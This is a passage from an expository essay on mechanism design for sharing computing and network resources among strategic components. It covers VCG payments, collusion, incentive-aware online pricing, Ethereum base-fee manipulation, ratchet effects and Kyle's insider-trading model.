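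These payments also remove the gain from the late jump described earlier, in which component 1 asked for nothing until the last round. Component 1 would still get 0.514 of the unit, but its private cost plus its VCG payment would total slightly more than the 0.5 it bears if it is honest.

The argument fails if the coordinator's method never gets close to the best division, as often happens when jobs need whole blocks of chips. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011), Nisan and Ronen note that VCG payments may not reward honesty when the algorithm beneath them is suboptimal. Suppose a coordinator with ten chips serves jobs in order of value per chip. Component 1 has a job that needs six chips and is worth 9, and component 2 has one that needs all ten and is worth 10. The coordinator serves component 1, which leaves too few chips for component 2. Component 1 must then pay the 10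 that component 2 lost, for a job worth only 9, so it would do better to pretend it had no job. This lie improves the division, but the components would now be guessing how to correct the coordinator's mistakes instead of reporting their needs.

### Honesty as a reply to honesty

Tanaka and colleagues guarantee that following the steps is an equilibrium. It is best for a component whatever the others' costs are, but only if the others follow their steps too. It is therefore not a dominant strategy, which would be best whatever the others did.

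The gap arises because a component in a distributed run answers prices during the run and reports its private cost afterwards, so that the coordinator can work out the payments. Suppose component 2 answers prices as though its cost were (z − 2/3)² but afterwards reports its true cost. If component 1 is honest, it gets 2/3 of the unit and pays 4/9, for a total cost of 5/9. If it answers prices with the same false cost, each component gets half and component 1's total falls to 1/2. Component 1 gains from lying because it pays for component 2's true cost, which the even split reduces. If each component had to submit one function for both purposes, honesty would be a dominant strategy.

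The theorems also assume that no component tampers with another's messages or with the calculation of payments, and that none leaves partway through to escape a large charge. If the components are software agents that can open and abandon accounts, the coordinator has to enforce that last condition separately.

### Participants who want to harm the others

The cost that component 2 reports after the run affects only component 1's payment, so component 2 neither gains nor loses by lying about it. Zhong and Angeli consider participants who would use this freedom to hurt one another.

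The agents choose a common plan that minimises the sum of their costs. One run includes all N agents, and N further runs each leave out a different agent to calculate that agent's payment. At the end of a run, every participating agent submits its answer and a central authority takes the median, so one false answer among many matching ones has no effect. The agents then report their costs at each of these outcomes, and the authority computes VCG payments.

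If each agent uses the same cost function in every run, honesty is a dominant strategy up to a small tolerance. But an agent can use different functions in different runs. In the two-component example, suppose component 2 claims that its private cost would be −10 if component 1 were absent. Component 1's payment is then 1/4 + 10, so it would rather withdraw and bear a private cost of 1. Component 2 then takes the whole unit and pays nothing, which lowers its total from 1/2 to zero, so it gains from the claim even if it has no wish to harm component 1.

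Zhong and Angeli prove that the simple scheme fails under this manipulation. In every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, one agent takes part and chooses the outcome alone, and threats of this kind keep all the others out.

The repair compares each agent's behaviour across the runs. During the runs, each agent reports its current position and the slope of its cost function there. A filter then checks whether all of an agent's reported slopes could belong to a single convex function. The authority also checks that the costs the agent reports afterwards fit those slopes. An agent that fails either check pays a surcharge that exceeds the scheme's tolerance and grows with the size of the inconsistency.

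Component 2 can still raise component 1's payment out of spite, because adding a constant to a cost function leaves its slopes unchanged. With half a unit, component 2 has a private cost of 1/4 and a slope of −1, so convexity requires the cost it claims for the whole unit to be at least 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. It can therefore claim −1/4 instead of the true cost of zero, which raises component 1's payment from 1/4 to 1/2, the amount component 1 would have paid at the ordinary price. Component 1 still prefers to take part, and it still does best by being honest because component 2 has to fix the constant in advance.

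Zhong and Angeli simulated the scheme with four electric cars that coordinate their charging over a day. When one car's agent understated its costs to raise the others' payments, its own payoff fell faster than theirs. However, the proofs assume that agents avoid anything that might trigger the filter and choose their false functions before the runs begin. Zhong and Angeli leave for future work the case where agents watch their neighbours and adapt their lies as they go. A capable AI agent could well do this.

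### What the payments cost

VCG payments rarely add up to zero. In a market with buyers and sellers, the coordinator may have to subsidise trade. Suppose a seller can supply a unit at a cost of 0.4 and a buyer values it at 1. The buyer pays 0.4, which is what its purchase costs the seller, and the seller receives 1, which is what its supply is worth to the buyer. The coordinator must cover the 0.6 difference.

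When all the components are buyers, the coordinator ends up with a surplus instead, and refunding it can make manipulation profitable again. In the two-component example, the coordinator collects 1/2. If it refunded this in equal parts, component 1 could gain by claiming that a shortage cost it 5/3 as much as it really does. It would get 5/8 of the unit, which would lower its private cost from 0.25 to 0.14. Its payment would rise from 0.25 to 0.39, but half of that increase would come back in the refund. Its total after the refund would be 0.219, compared with 0.25 if it were honest. To be safe, a component's refund cannot depend on anything that component does. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids For Allocation of a Divisible Good* (2016) designs rebates that return most of the surplus, for cases such as a parent department that divides a resource among its units and does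 not want to profit from them.

Chen and Wang balance payments exactly in joint model training by having neighbouring agents pay each other. After each round, two neighbours compare how much their latest changes to the model differ from their previous ones, and the agent with the larger difference pays the other. The scheme needs no central server or extra runs, and an agent's total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts. But an agent that only wants to disrupt the system could send tiny updates and collect payments, so Chen and Wang exclude such agents. The scheme would also fail to penalise the lie in the two-component example, because a component that claims (z − 2/3)² changes its demand by exactly as much in each round as an honest one, so neither would pay the other.

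With 100 components, VCG payments require 101 runs instead of one. Tanaka and colleagues note that setting k_i to zero avoids the extra runs and keeps honesty optimal. But each component would then pay the other 99 components' entire private costs, or 24.75, for half a unit. It would do better to take nothing, at a private cost of 1. It is more practical to do the extra runs only for the largest components, since a small one pays almost the same under either rule.

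The prices can also look unfair. In one of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, two bidders each win one of two identical items after bidding 12 for a single item. One pays 8 and the other pays 1, because the bidder who pays 1 would have valued a second item much more than the other bidder would.

**Collusion.** If both components in the running example report half their true cost, the division stays the same and each payment falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Each component's total drops from 1/2 to 3/8. Separate owners would have an incentive to stop colluding, because a component that reported its true cost while the other still reported half would lower its own total further, to 1/3. Copies of one AI model that share a bidding rule would not have this incentive.

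When bidders want packages of items, even losing bidders can profit by colluding. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and two others will each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both licences. If the other two each bid $2 billion, they win one licence each and pay nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the value that the remaining bidders receive, as measured by their bids. A single bidder could do the same by using two accounts.

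This trick and the false accounts stop working if the items are substitutes for every bidder, as when they are units of a single resource and each additional unit is worth less than the last. The items are not substitutes for a training job that needs a whole cluster, or for one that needs chips and memory in fixed proportions. Even one such bidder can bring the problem back.

A Groves payment influences a component only if the component weighs the payment against its private cost. A payment in credits that have no outside use does not have that effect, so a team in Google's chip market would have little reason to care about a VCG charge as long as it had enough credits to cover it.

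Budget limits can prevent bidders from bidding their true values even with real money. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a bidder that has $1.2 billion to spend and values each of two licences at $1 billion. It would never have to pay more than $0.8 billion, but it cannot bid the $2 billion that the pair is worth to it. Its best bid for a single licence is below $400 million if a certain rival stays out and above $800 million if that rival competes, so it has to guess what the rival will do.

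All of this applies to dividing the resource once. Charging the same way each round fails when demand in one round also changes later prices.

### Simpler rules

Caragiannis and colleagues regard VCG as impractical for dividing resources and prefer Kelly-style rules, which need far less information. A coordinator might also consider limits that involve no new payments.

A cap on any one component's share is the easiest remedy to apply, but it does little against a buyer that gains by taking less. In the two-component example, a cap above 1/3 does not stop component 1 from cutting its share to 1/3. A cap below 1/3 raises the combined private cost more than the manipulation does. With a cap of 1/10, that cost is 0.82, compared with 0.56 under manipulation and 0.5 in the efficient division.

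Limiting how many components one operator controls works much better. In the earlier example, an operator running half the components gained 1/12 per component by bidding for them jointly. With a 5% cap, it would gain only 0.0006 per component. To enforce a cap, the coordinator would have to know who really controls each component, including those whose owners buy the same bidding software. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that the proof that honest bidding is optimal under VCG payments still holds when the coordinator chooses the best division within a limit on concentration, so caps can also be combined with VCG payments.

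Electricity markets cap offers instead of shares. When a power company fails a test of market power, the market operator can replace its offer with one based on the plant's estimated costs. The equivalent for a buyer is a floor on the need it may claim, which also depends on an estimate. As the previous section showed, component 1 keeps more than half of its gain from lying even when the coordinator knows its cost to within 20%. If the coordinator sets the floor 20% too high, an honest component 1 has to buy more than it wants, and its total rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Outsiders can check much of a power plant's cost from the price of fuel, but they have no similar way to check the cost of a delayed computing job.

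*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) surveys another approach, a family of rules descended from Kelly's that keeps the VCG principle but has each component submit only a single number, θ. The coordinator treats θ as if it described a complete cost function of a standard shape, such as −θ ln z, and uses these stand-in functions to compute the division and the VCG payments. With this shape, the components share the resource in proportion to their numbers, as under Kelly's rule, but component 1 pays θ_2 ln(1/z_2).

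The stand-ins need not resemble the true costs, because each component adjusts its number until its true marginal benefit equals the marginal charge, which is the same for every component. In the variant where a shortage costs component 2 three times as much, θ_1 = 0.375 and θ_2 = 1.125 form a Nash equilibrium. The resulting shares are 1/4 and 3/4, which is the efficient division. Kelly's own rule gave 0.37 and 0.63 when both components anticipated the price.

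But a component needs to know the others' bids to find its own best bid, so no single bid is always best. Zhong and Angeli note that some mechanisms that rely on Nash equilibrium do not include a procedure guaranteed to reach it. The rule above also has bad equilibria. In the original example with equal costs, if component 1 bids 2 and component 2 bids 0, component 1 gets the whole unit for nothing. Component 2 cannot gain by bidding more, because even a small share would cost it more than the share is worth. An AI component that could commit to a high bid before the others might therefore take everything without paying.

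## When today's demand changes tomorrow's price

Many coordinators allocate the resource in every round instead of waiting for a final price. They charge for it at the current price, then adjust the price for the next round. A VCG payment makes honest reporting optimal when the resource is divided once, but in these systems a component's demand also affects the price it pays in later rounds.

Dai and colleagues distinguish two effects of a misreport. The direct effect is the change in what the component receives and pays in the current round. The indirect effect is the change in the price the coordinator sets for later rounds, because a different allocation uses different amounts of the resource.

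### Losing a little now for a lower price later

Suppose the coordinator in the two-component example allocates and charges in every round, with γ = 1/2 and a starting price of 1. Component 1 requests 1/3 of a unit instead of 1/2. The coordinator has already announced the first-round price, so the smaller request raises component 1's total cost from 0.75 to 0.778.

The price then falls to 0.917, 0.854 and 0.807, as it did when component 1 made the same constant request in the one-off division. Component 1 breaks even in round 2, then saves 0.021 in round 3 and 0.036 in round 4, which together exceed the initial loss. All of the gain is indirect, because the direct effect here is a loss.

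How much component 1 should hold back depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ, which means that a saving of 1 in the next round counts as δ today. An extra unit of demand today raises the next price by 1/2. Component 2 then buys less, so a quarter of the increase fades in each round, and the following prices are higher by 3/8, 9/32 and so on. Once its demand has settled, component 1 stops buying when

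−v′(z) = λ + (δz/2)(1 + ¾δ + (¾δ)² + …).

| Discount factor δ | Component 1's long-run demand | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.371 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.338 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.67 |

A component that ignores future savings behaves like a price-taker, however large it is. If it does not discount them at all, it requests 1/3, as it would in a one-off division.

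With γ = 1/2, a fully patient component cannot do better in the long run by varying its demand. But with γ above 4/3, the price overshoots so much that component 1 gains by asking for more every other round, when the price is low, provided the coordinator can serve the brief overloads.

### Payments, frozen prices and random offers

Dai and colleagues study a planner who has one indivisible item, such as time on a GPU cluster, to give away in each of T rounds. Each of K agents has a private value for the item between 0 and 1, redrawn every round. Serving an agent also uses up long-term budgets for energy or money, and everyone can see how much.

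The standard method keeps a shadow price for each budget. It takes each agent's reported value, subtracts the cost of the budgets that agent would use, gives the item to the agent with the highest result, and updates the prices. This is a primal-dual method because it alternates between choosing an allocation (the primal part) and adjusting prices (the dual part). Dai and colleagues add three safeguards to make the method incentive-aware.

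The first is a payment that removes the direct gain from lying. Suppose one budget has a price of 0.5 per unit. Agent A values the item at 0.9 and would use 0.8 units of the budget, so its adjusted value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Agent B values the item at 0.7 and would use 0.2 units, so its adjusted value is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B wins and pays 0.1 for the budget it uses plus A's adjusted value of 0.5, a total of 0.6. This is the lowest value B could have reported and still won, so B cannot reduce its payment by reporting less. If A had exaggerated enough to win, it would have paid 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for an item worth 0.9 to it.

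This payment does not remove the indirect gain, because an agent can still lower the next price by deliberately losing a round if the winner uses less of the budget than the agent would have. The planner therefore also freezes its prices for a block of rounds, called an epoch, and updates them at the end using what happened over the whole epoch. An agent that misreports early in an epoch then has to wait many rounds to benefit.

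In the two-component example, suppose the coordinator holds the price for 100 rounds and then adjusts it by half the average excess demand. A component with δ = 0.9 would ask for almost exactly half a unit in most rounds and about 0.49 in the last, compared with 0.371 if the price were updated every round. But freezing the price has no effect on a component with δ = 1, which would still ask for 1/3, because the lower price comes later but then lasts for 100 rounds.

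Finally, the planner discourages small misreports by occasionally ignoring the usual rule. In an epoch of E rounds, each round has a 1/E chance of becoming an exploration round. The planner then picks one agent and a price between 0 and 1 at random, and sells the item to that agent at that price if the agent's report is at least as high. An agent that overstates its value may have to buy at a loss, and one that understates it may miss a profitable purchase. If the report differs from the true value by m, the average loss per offer is m²/2.

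### How patient the agents can be

The proof compares this penalty with the most an agent could gain from changing later prices. A misreport of size m has an expected penalty of at least m²/(2KE), including the chance that the planner picks a particular agent. If r rounds remain in the epoch, the discounted gain is at most δ^r/(1 − δ).

With five agents, an epoch of 1,000 rounds and a misreport of 0.2, the penalty is 0.000004. If δ is 0.9, the possible gain is smaller than this penalty when at least 140 rounds remain. The proof therefore rules out such a misreport in the first 860 rounds but not near the end of the epoch.

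If δ is 0.99, the proof needs nearly 1,700 remaining rounds, so it can't rule out profitable manipulation in a 1,000-round epoch. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would be very impatient in a market that clears once a minute, since it would value a saving an hour away at less than 1% of the full amount. For software working for a company that discounts money by 5% a year, the argument would apply only if the epoch lasted several centuries. The agent might still fail to find a profitable manipulation in a shorter epoch, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

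Dai and colleagues justify the discounting by citing limited planning horizons and uncertainty about the future. Both reasons are plausible for people with changing needs. They apply less to an AI component that runs the same service for months, unless its designer gives it a short planning horizon.

The theorem also assumes that values and budget use are independent from round to round, and that agents know the distributions of the other agents' values. It proves that a nearly truthful equilibrium exists, but not that learning agents will find it.

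### What it costs to update prices less often

Regret here is how far the total value falls short of that of the best allocation a planner could have chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the simpler version of the mechanism has regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the numbers of agents and budgets. It uses T^(2/3) epochs of T^(1/3) rounds each and never exceeds a budget.

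If the agents were honest, regret could be of order √T instead of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The regret is higher because a planner that rarely changes its prices also learns the right prices slowly. With L epochs, slow learning adds a worst-case loss of order T/√L, and misallocations around price changes add a loss of order L. The two losses balance when L is of order T^(2/3), which makes the total regret of order T^(2/3) as well.

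A more elaborate version gets back to √T by predicting demand. Since past reports were nearly truthful, the planner can take a candidate price, rerun past rounds at that price and calculate how much of each budget the winners would have used. The price and the prediction depend on each other, so the planner searches for a price that is consistent with the demand predicted at that price. Dai and colleagues leave open how to do this search efficiently in general and use an approximation in their experiments.

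### What learning agents did

In the experiments, the agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each possible report in each situation. They played the same 1,000-round game 1,000 times, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives total value as a percentage of the best possible with hindsight. The middle column shows results for the better of two standard methods designed for honest agents.

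| Setting | Standard method | Incentive-aware mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Online packing: each request uses several tight budgets | 67.8% | 85.0% |
| Agents are unavailable at random | 59.0% | 85.5% |
| One agent uses one budget and the rest share another | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| More valuable requests use more of the budgets | 53.0% | 81.3% |
| Up to three units per round | 69.8% | 88.9% |

These gaps reflect more than price manipulation, because agents never pay the shadow prices that the standard methods use to help decide who wins, so exaggerating costs them nothing. In online packing, the rank correlation between agents' values and their reports was at most 0.06 under the standard methods, so the reports gave almost no information about who needed the item. The correlation was 0.75 under the incentive-aware mechanism.

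Dai and colleagues isolated the indirect effect in the third setting, where it is easy to trace. If an agent understates its value, the item is more likely to go to an agent that uses the other budget, which raises that budget's price and helps the first agent win later. Dai and colleagues compared the full mechanism with a version that kept the payments but updated prices every round and never explored.

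Payments alone produced a higher total value than the full mechanism, 92.6% compared with 89.3%. However, reports were slightly more truthful under the full mechanism, with a rank correlation of 0.341 compared with 0.304. The full mechanism also chose the agent with the highest true adjusted value at current prices more often, in 53.5% of rounds compared with 45.9%. A version with payments and frozen prices but no exploration reached 90.7%.

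In this setting, the entire improvement over the standard method comes from payments. With payments in place, price manipulation can cause at most the remaining 7.4 points of lost value, and the safeguards against it lost more value than they saved. Frozen prices respond late to real changes in demand, and exploration rounds sometimes give the item to the wrong agent or to nobody.

The theory predicts little protection in a game this short anyway. Its formula gives epochs of only ten rounds for a 1,000-round game, far too short for the penalty to outweigh the possible gain at δ = 0.9. The full mechanism might do better over longer periods or against agents that plan better than these small neural networks. But for a short run, a designer who cares mainly about total value would do better to start with payments alone.

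The version that predicts demand raised total value in online packing from 85.0% to 87.4%, but each price update took 117 milliseconds instead of less than 1 millisecond. In the third setting, it reduced total value from 89.3% to 85.6% because small price changes switched many allocations at once and the search often failed to find a consistent price.

### Ethereum's base fee

The blockchain Ethereum has used a public price rule since August 2021, when it adopted a change called EIP-1559. Users pay for computation in units called gas, and the network groups their transactions into blocks. Each block has a target size s* and a maximum of twice that. If a block has size s, the base fee b per unit of gas changes to

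b_new = b × (1 + φ(s − s*)/s*), with φ = 1/8.

The base fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. The network destroys, or "burns", the base fee, so the block's producer receives only a tip. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, explains that if producers kept the base fee, they could refund part of it to users in private deals, and the official price would no longer determine what users actually pay.

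The fee for a block depends only on earlier blocks, so a producer can't change the fee for its own block. Roughgarden proved that a producer does best by following the rules if it cares only about that block. But a producer decides which transactions to include, so it can indirectly lower the fee for the next block by making demand look low.

*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) analyses a producer that does this. Suppose the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4. On its turn, the producer publishes an empty block and gives up its tips, and the base fee falls to 87.5. If the network also picks it to produce the next block, it fills that block only to the target size, which keeps the fee at 87.5.

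At the lower fee, more users want space than the block can hold, so they are willing to offer larger tips. Azouvi and colleagues assume that users keep a share α of the usual tip as their reward for adapting. With α = 0.5, users pay a total of 102 per unit of gas instead of 104, and the producer gets 14.5 instead of 4.

The network picks producers at random, in proportion to the computing power or currency they commit. A producer with a share p of the total produces on average 1/(1 − p) blocks in a row once its turn begins. Honest behaviour earns it 4/(1 − p) per run, in tips per unit of gas at the target size. Manipulation earns nothing on the first block and 14.5 on each later one, or 14.5p/(1 − p). Manipulation therefore pays if p exceeds 4/14.5, or about 28%. In general, with a usual tip of ε and a normal base fee of b*, the condition is

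p > ε/(φb* + (1 − α)ε).

A producer with a 30% share would earn 6.2 per run instead of 5.7. When Azouvi and colleagues wrote, one entity held more than 30% of the currency committed to producing Ethereum blocks. The threshold is very sensitive to tips, because the producer gives them up. If tips were 1% of the base fee instead of 4%, the producer would need only an 8% share, and if they were 10%, it would need 57%.

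Ethereum producers currently learn their turns at least 32 blocks in advance, which makes the gamble safer. A producer can wait until it has two blocks in a row and then earn 14.5 from them instead of the 8 it would get by producing both honestly. At these tips, even a producer with a 1% share would profit on the rare occasions when it had consecutive turns.

### Others who gain from the lower fee

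Another producer whose turn comes while the fee is low could fill its block to the maximum and collect extra tips, but this would push the fee back up. It might do better to stop at the target size and keep the fee low for its own next turn. If the first producer has 30% and a double-size block would bring in only 20% more tips, a second producer with about 22% gains by stopping at the target size, even if the two never communicate.

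A large user could also start the manipulation by paying a producer to publish an empty block. The bribe has to exceed the tips from a target-size block. In the example, the bribe pays off if the user plans to use at least 32% of the target size in the next block at the reduced fee and other users are slow to raise their tips.

The manipulating producer, the other producers and the users who adapt can all gain. Much of their gain comes from the base fee that the network no longer burns. Roughgarden compares burning to a company buying back its shares, since it makes every remaining coin more valuable. When the network burns less, everyone who holds the currency therefore loses. As in the two-component example, the participants closest to the manipulation have little reason to complain. Users who do not adapt may have to wait longer, because others outbid them for the limited space.

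### Making the fee harder to push

Halving φ to 1/16 would raise the threshold from 28% to 48%, but the fee would also respond half as fast to real changes in demand. Azouvi and colleagues show that averaging the sizes of the last two blocks instead makes the problem worse. With averaging, an empty block lowers the fee only to 93.75, but the fee stays there even if the next block is full, so the producer has another chance to profit.

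They propose a weighted average in which older blocks count for less and less:

s_avg = (1 − q) × latest size + q × previous s_avg.

With q = 1/2, an empty block again lowers the fee to 93.75, but a full block after it brings the fee back to 96.7. In simulations, this made the manipulation unprofitable over a wide range of shares and tips. It also slightly slows the response to real demand. If demand doubled the right price, the fee would take seven full blocks to catch up instead of six.

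Ethereum still used the original update with the factor of 1/8 in October 2026 (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026, *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*). Ethereum plans to meter the growth of stored data separately, which addresses a different problem.

There is little evidence that producers plan across blocks. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (Stichler, 2025) analysed about two years of data on builders, the specialised firms that assemble blocks for many producers. Builders had fewer runs of consecutive blocks than chance would predict, although the longest run was 25 blocks. Which builders were active was almost unrelated to the base fee's volatility. Builders who profited from moving the fee would probably have sought longer runs and been more active when the fee was volatile, though this is not a direct test for deliberately empty blocks.

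### Saving heavy use for the end

Large users can exploit the same kind of rule by choosing when to use the network. Berger and colleagues look for the cheapest way to use a given amount of gas over a fixed period. If the price starts high, the cheapest plan is usually to use nothing until the price falls to its minimum, then use exactly the target amount for as long as possible, and use the rest in a burst at the end. The price climbs throughout the burst, but by then the user has bought all the other gas at the minimum.

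The running example resembles the settings of Robinhood Chain, where the price rises slowly when use exceeds 10 million gas per second and much faster when it exceeds 60 million. Suppose someone wants to use an average of 11 million gas per second for 30 days, starting at the minimum price. Steady use would gradually push the price to 20 times the minimum. Using 10 million per second for most of the month and 60 million for about the last 14 hours ends at the same price but costs about a quarter as much.

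Whoever uses the network next faces the high price. Even if nobody used it, the price would take three days to return to the minimum.

Berger and colleagues use the cheapest plan to set the rule's parameters. The designer chooses a limit on the network's long-run use and an amount of money that nobody could plausibly spend on exceeding it, then makes the price response steep enough that even the cheapest plan for exceeding the limit costs at least that much. This needs no assumptions about what users value or how patient they are. It protects the network from overuse, but does not stop a large user from shifting costs to others while staying within the limit.

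### When a budget follows past use

A price that rises with use gives a component a reason to use less. A budget signal based on past use encourages it to use more, because if it uses less today, it gets less tomorrow.

Suppose one more unit of use today raises the next price by κ and the component's next allotment by θ. Let z′ be the amount it expects to buy next time, and w the value to it of one more unit of allotment then. Counting only the next round, it should stop when

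−v′(z) = λ + δ(κz′ − θw).

If a coordinator uses only a price, θ is zero, so the component stops early. If it uses only a budget, κ is zero, and the component continues past the point where the resource is worth its current cost. If it uses both, the two distortions cancel only when κz′ equals θw.

For example, a team might have 100 chips and need only 60 this month but all 100 next month, when each missing chip will cost it 10. The coordinator moves each allotment halfway towards the previous month's use. If the team uses 60 chips, it will have 80 next month and lose 200. It can avoid this by running pointless jobs on the 40 spare chips, which is worth doing if it costs less than 5 per chip. The coordinator then records full use, as if the team needed all its chips.

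Economists know this problem from Soviet factories, where planners set targets for output. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between today's reward and tomorrow's more ambitious target. A factory facing output targets hides how much it can produce, which is the reverse of the incentive for a team facing a budget to hide how little it needs.

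In Weitzman's model, the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that real planners rarely do. In their two-period model, the planner judges a firm's productivity from its first-period output and then offers new terms. A productive firm earns more when the planner believes it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less in the first period to maintain that belief. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay more for each extra unit in the first period than would be best if there were no second period.

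A coordinator of computing resources could likewise pay teams for the chips they give back. In the example, any payment above 5 per chip would make it worthwhile for the team to return its spare chips. The coordinator could also promise to restore the full allotment next month, but the team would have to believe the promise. A published program is easier to trust than a manager's assurance, unless the program's owner often changes it.

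The ratchet effect also depends on whether participants can go elsewhere. In an experiment with firms and workers, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. An AI component that can get chips from only one internal pool is closer to the case without competition.

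Targets and budgets can follow past results without anyone gaming them. *The Ratchet Effect*, which surveyed managers annually from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well considered their next targets easier to meet, which suggests that the increases did not punish them, and the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. A team's budget may also grow because its workload is growing. To find out whether the team is padding its use, a coordinator would have to look at what the extra chips were doing.

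It could also compare teams. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Yin and others that keeps agents honest without payments by checking each agent's reports against everyone else's. The scheme works only if all the agents draw their needs from the same distribution, so that an unusual pattern of reports is a sign of lying. Components that run the same software could defeat it without colluding, because if they all inflate their use in the same way, none looks unusual.

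## Influence that comes from information rather than size

A component with modest demand can also move a price if others think it has information they lack. Suppose a team that forecasts a company's computing needs orders 50 chips for next month from a pool of 10,000. If other teams take the order as a sign of a busy month and rush to order too, the price will rise far more than it would from the 50-chip order alone. Measures based on market share would miss this team's influence.

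Economists have mostly studied this kind of influence in financial markets, where any order might come from someone with better information.

### A trader who knows the value

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows an asset's true value, v. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash. Competing market makers take the other side of every order.

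In the one-period version, everyone else knows only that v follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. The informed trader orders x units. The noise traders order a random total u, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The market makers see only the sum, y = x + u, and competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given y.

Suppose that this price is p₀ + κy, so that κ is the price impact of one more unit. (Kyle's own symbol is λ, which here already stands for the shared price.) Since u averages zero, the informed trader's expected profit is

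(v − p₀)x − κx²,

which is highest at x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2κ). The market makers allow for this rule when they estimate v. The slope of their estimate is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

κ = βσ_v²/(β²σ_v² + σ_u²).

Substituting κ = 1/(2β) gives β²σ_v² = σ_u², and therefore

β = σ_u/σ_v and κ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

Kyle showed that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are straight lines.

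For example, suppose p₀ is $100, σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 1,000 units. Then β is 100 units per dollar and κ is half a cent per unit. If the true value is $110, the informed trader has these options.

| Order | Expected price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $105.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $107.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $110.00 | 0 |

The trader stops at 1,000 units, although each unit is still worth $5 more than it costs, because a larger order would raise the price of every unit. The price therefore moves only halfway to the true value on average. The market makers' uncertainty, measured as variance, also falls by half, which reduces their typical error from $10 to about $7.

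The price stays just as informative when there is more noise. If σ_u doubles, the informed trader can hide an order twice as large, so the expected price is still $105 and the profit, which comes from the noise traders' losses, doubles to $10,000. In Kyle's full model, trading takes place in a sequence of auctions, and as the time between them approaches zero, the price comes to reflect all of the trader's information by the end.

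κ does not depend on scarcity, because the market makers will supply any quantity. A noise trader's order for 1,000 units also raises the price by $5, since the market makers cannot tell who sent it. If they could, the order would not move the price.

### When several traders have influence

If several traders know v, they compete away part of the profit. With I informed traders, each orders (v − p₀)/((I + 1)κ), and κ becomes √I × σ_v/((I + 1)σ_u). For the same true value of $110, the results are as follows.

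| Informed traders | Order of each | Expected price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $105.00 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 707 | $106.67 | $4,714 |
| 10 | 316 | $109.09 | $2,875 |
| 100 | 100 | $109.90 | $990 |

Kyle's 1989 sequel, *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, drops the market makers and has traders submit demand schedules, which state how much they would buy at each price. No trader in that model takes the price as given.

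The earlier example of N components sharing N/2 units shows what schedules do to price impact, even without private information. Suppose that supply varies slightly at random, so that the whole schedule matters, and that each component asks for b(2 − λ). A price-taker would set b = 1/2. If all the components anticipate the price, the equilibrium value is

b = (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)),

and each component's price impact is 2/(N − 2), compared with 2/(N − 1) when the others are price-takers. With ten components, the price at average supply is 0.875 instead of 1. With two, no such equilibrium exists, because each component responds less to the price as the other does, until neither responds at all.

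### When the price comes from a formula

A coordinator that runs the ordinary price update raises the price by γ for each unit of excess demand, no matter who asks for the unit or why. It infers nothing from the orders, so an order that Kyle's market makers would ignore as uninformed moves this price as much as any other order of the same size.

Information can help even a component that is too small to affect prices. If it knows that prices will rise tomorrow, it can save money by doing its work today. A component can also use information to move a price with a small change in its demand. In the earlier example with 2N − 1 chips, a component that knew demand was exactly one chip too high could bring the price from 10 to zero by asking for one chip fewer.

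Some coordinators treat demand as evidence. PJM uses auctions to buy enough capacity for forecast demand, so a planned data centre can raise the price years before it uses any power.

Other components may also draw inferences from a mechanical price. Suppose component 2 in the two-component example is unsure how much it will need. It expects a price of 1, and takes every 0.10 above or below that as a sign that the resource is worth 0.05 more or less to it. Its demand becomes 3/4 − λ/4, which responds half as much to the price as before, so component 1's price impact doubles from 2 to 4. Component 1's best demand is now 0.3, which lowers the price to 0.2 and its own total cost to 0.55, compared with a minimum of 0.67 without the inference.

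Component 2 is naive here because it does not account for component 1's incentive to hold back. Kyle's market makers do account for it, and they are right on average.

What others know about a component can also hurt it. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), a simulated market for learning agents, includes a trader that must buy or sell a predictable quantity. When no informed trader was present, the market makers learned to exploit this trader's predictability, and prices could reach the edge of the permitted range. A coordinator that sets prices for profit could similarly exploit an AI component with a known workload and a fixed deadline.

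### Algorithms that learned to hold back

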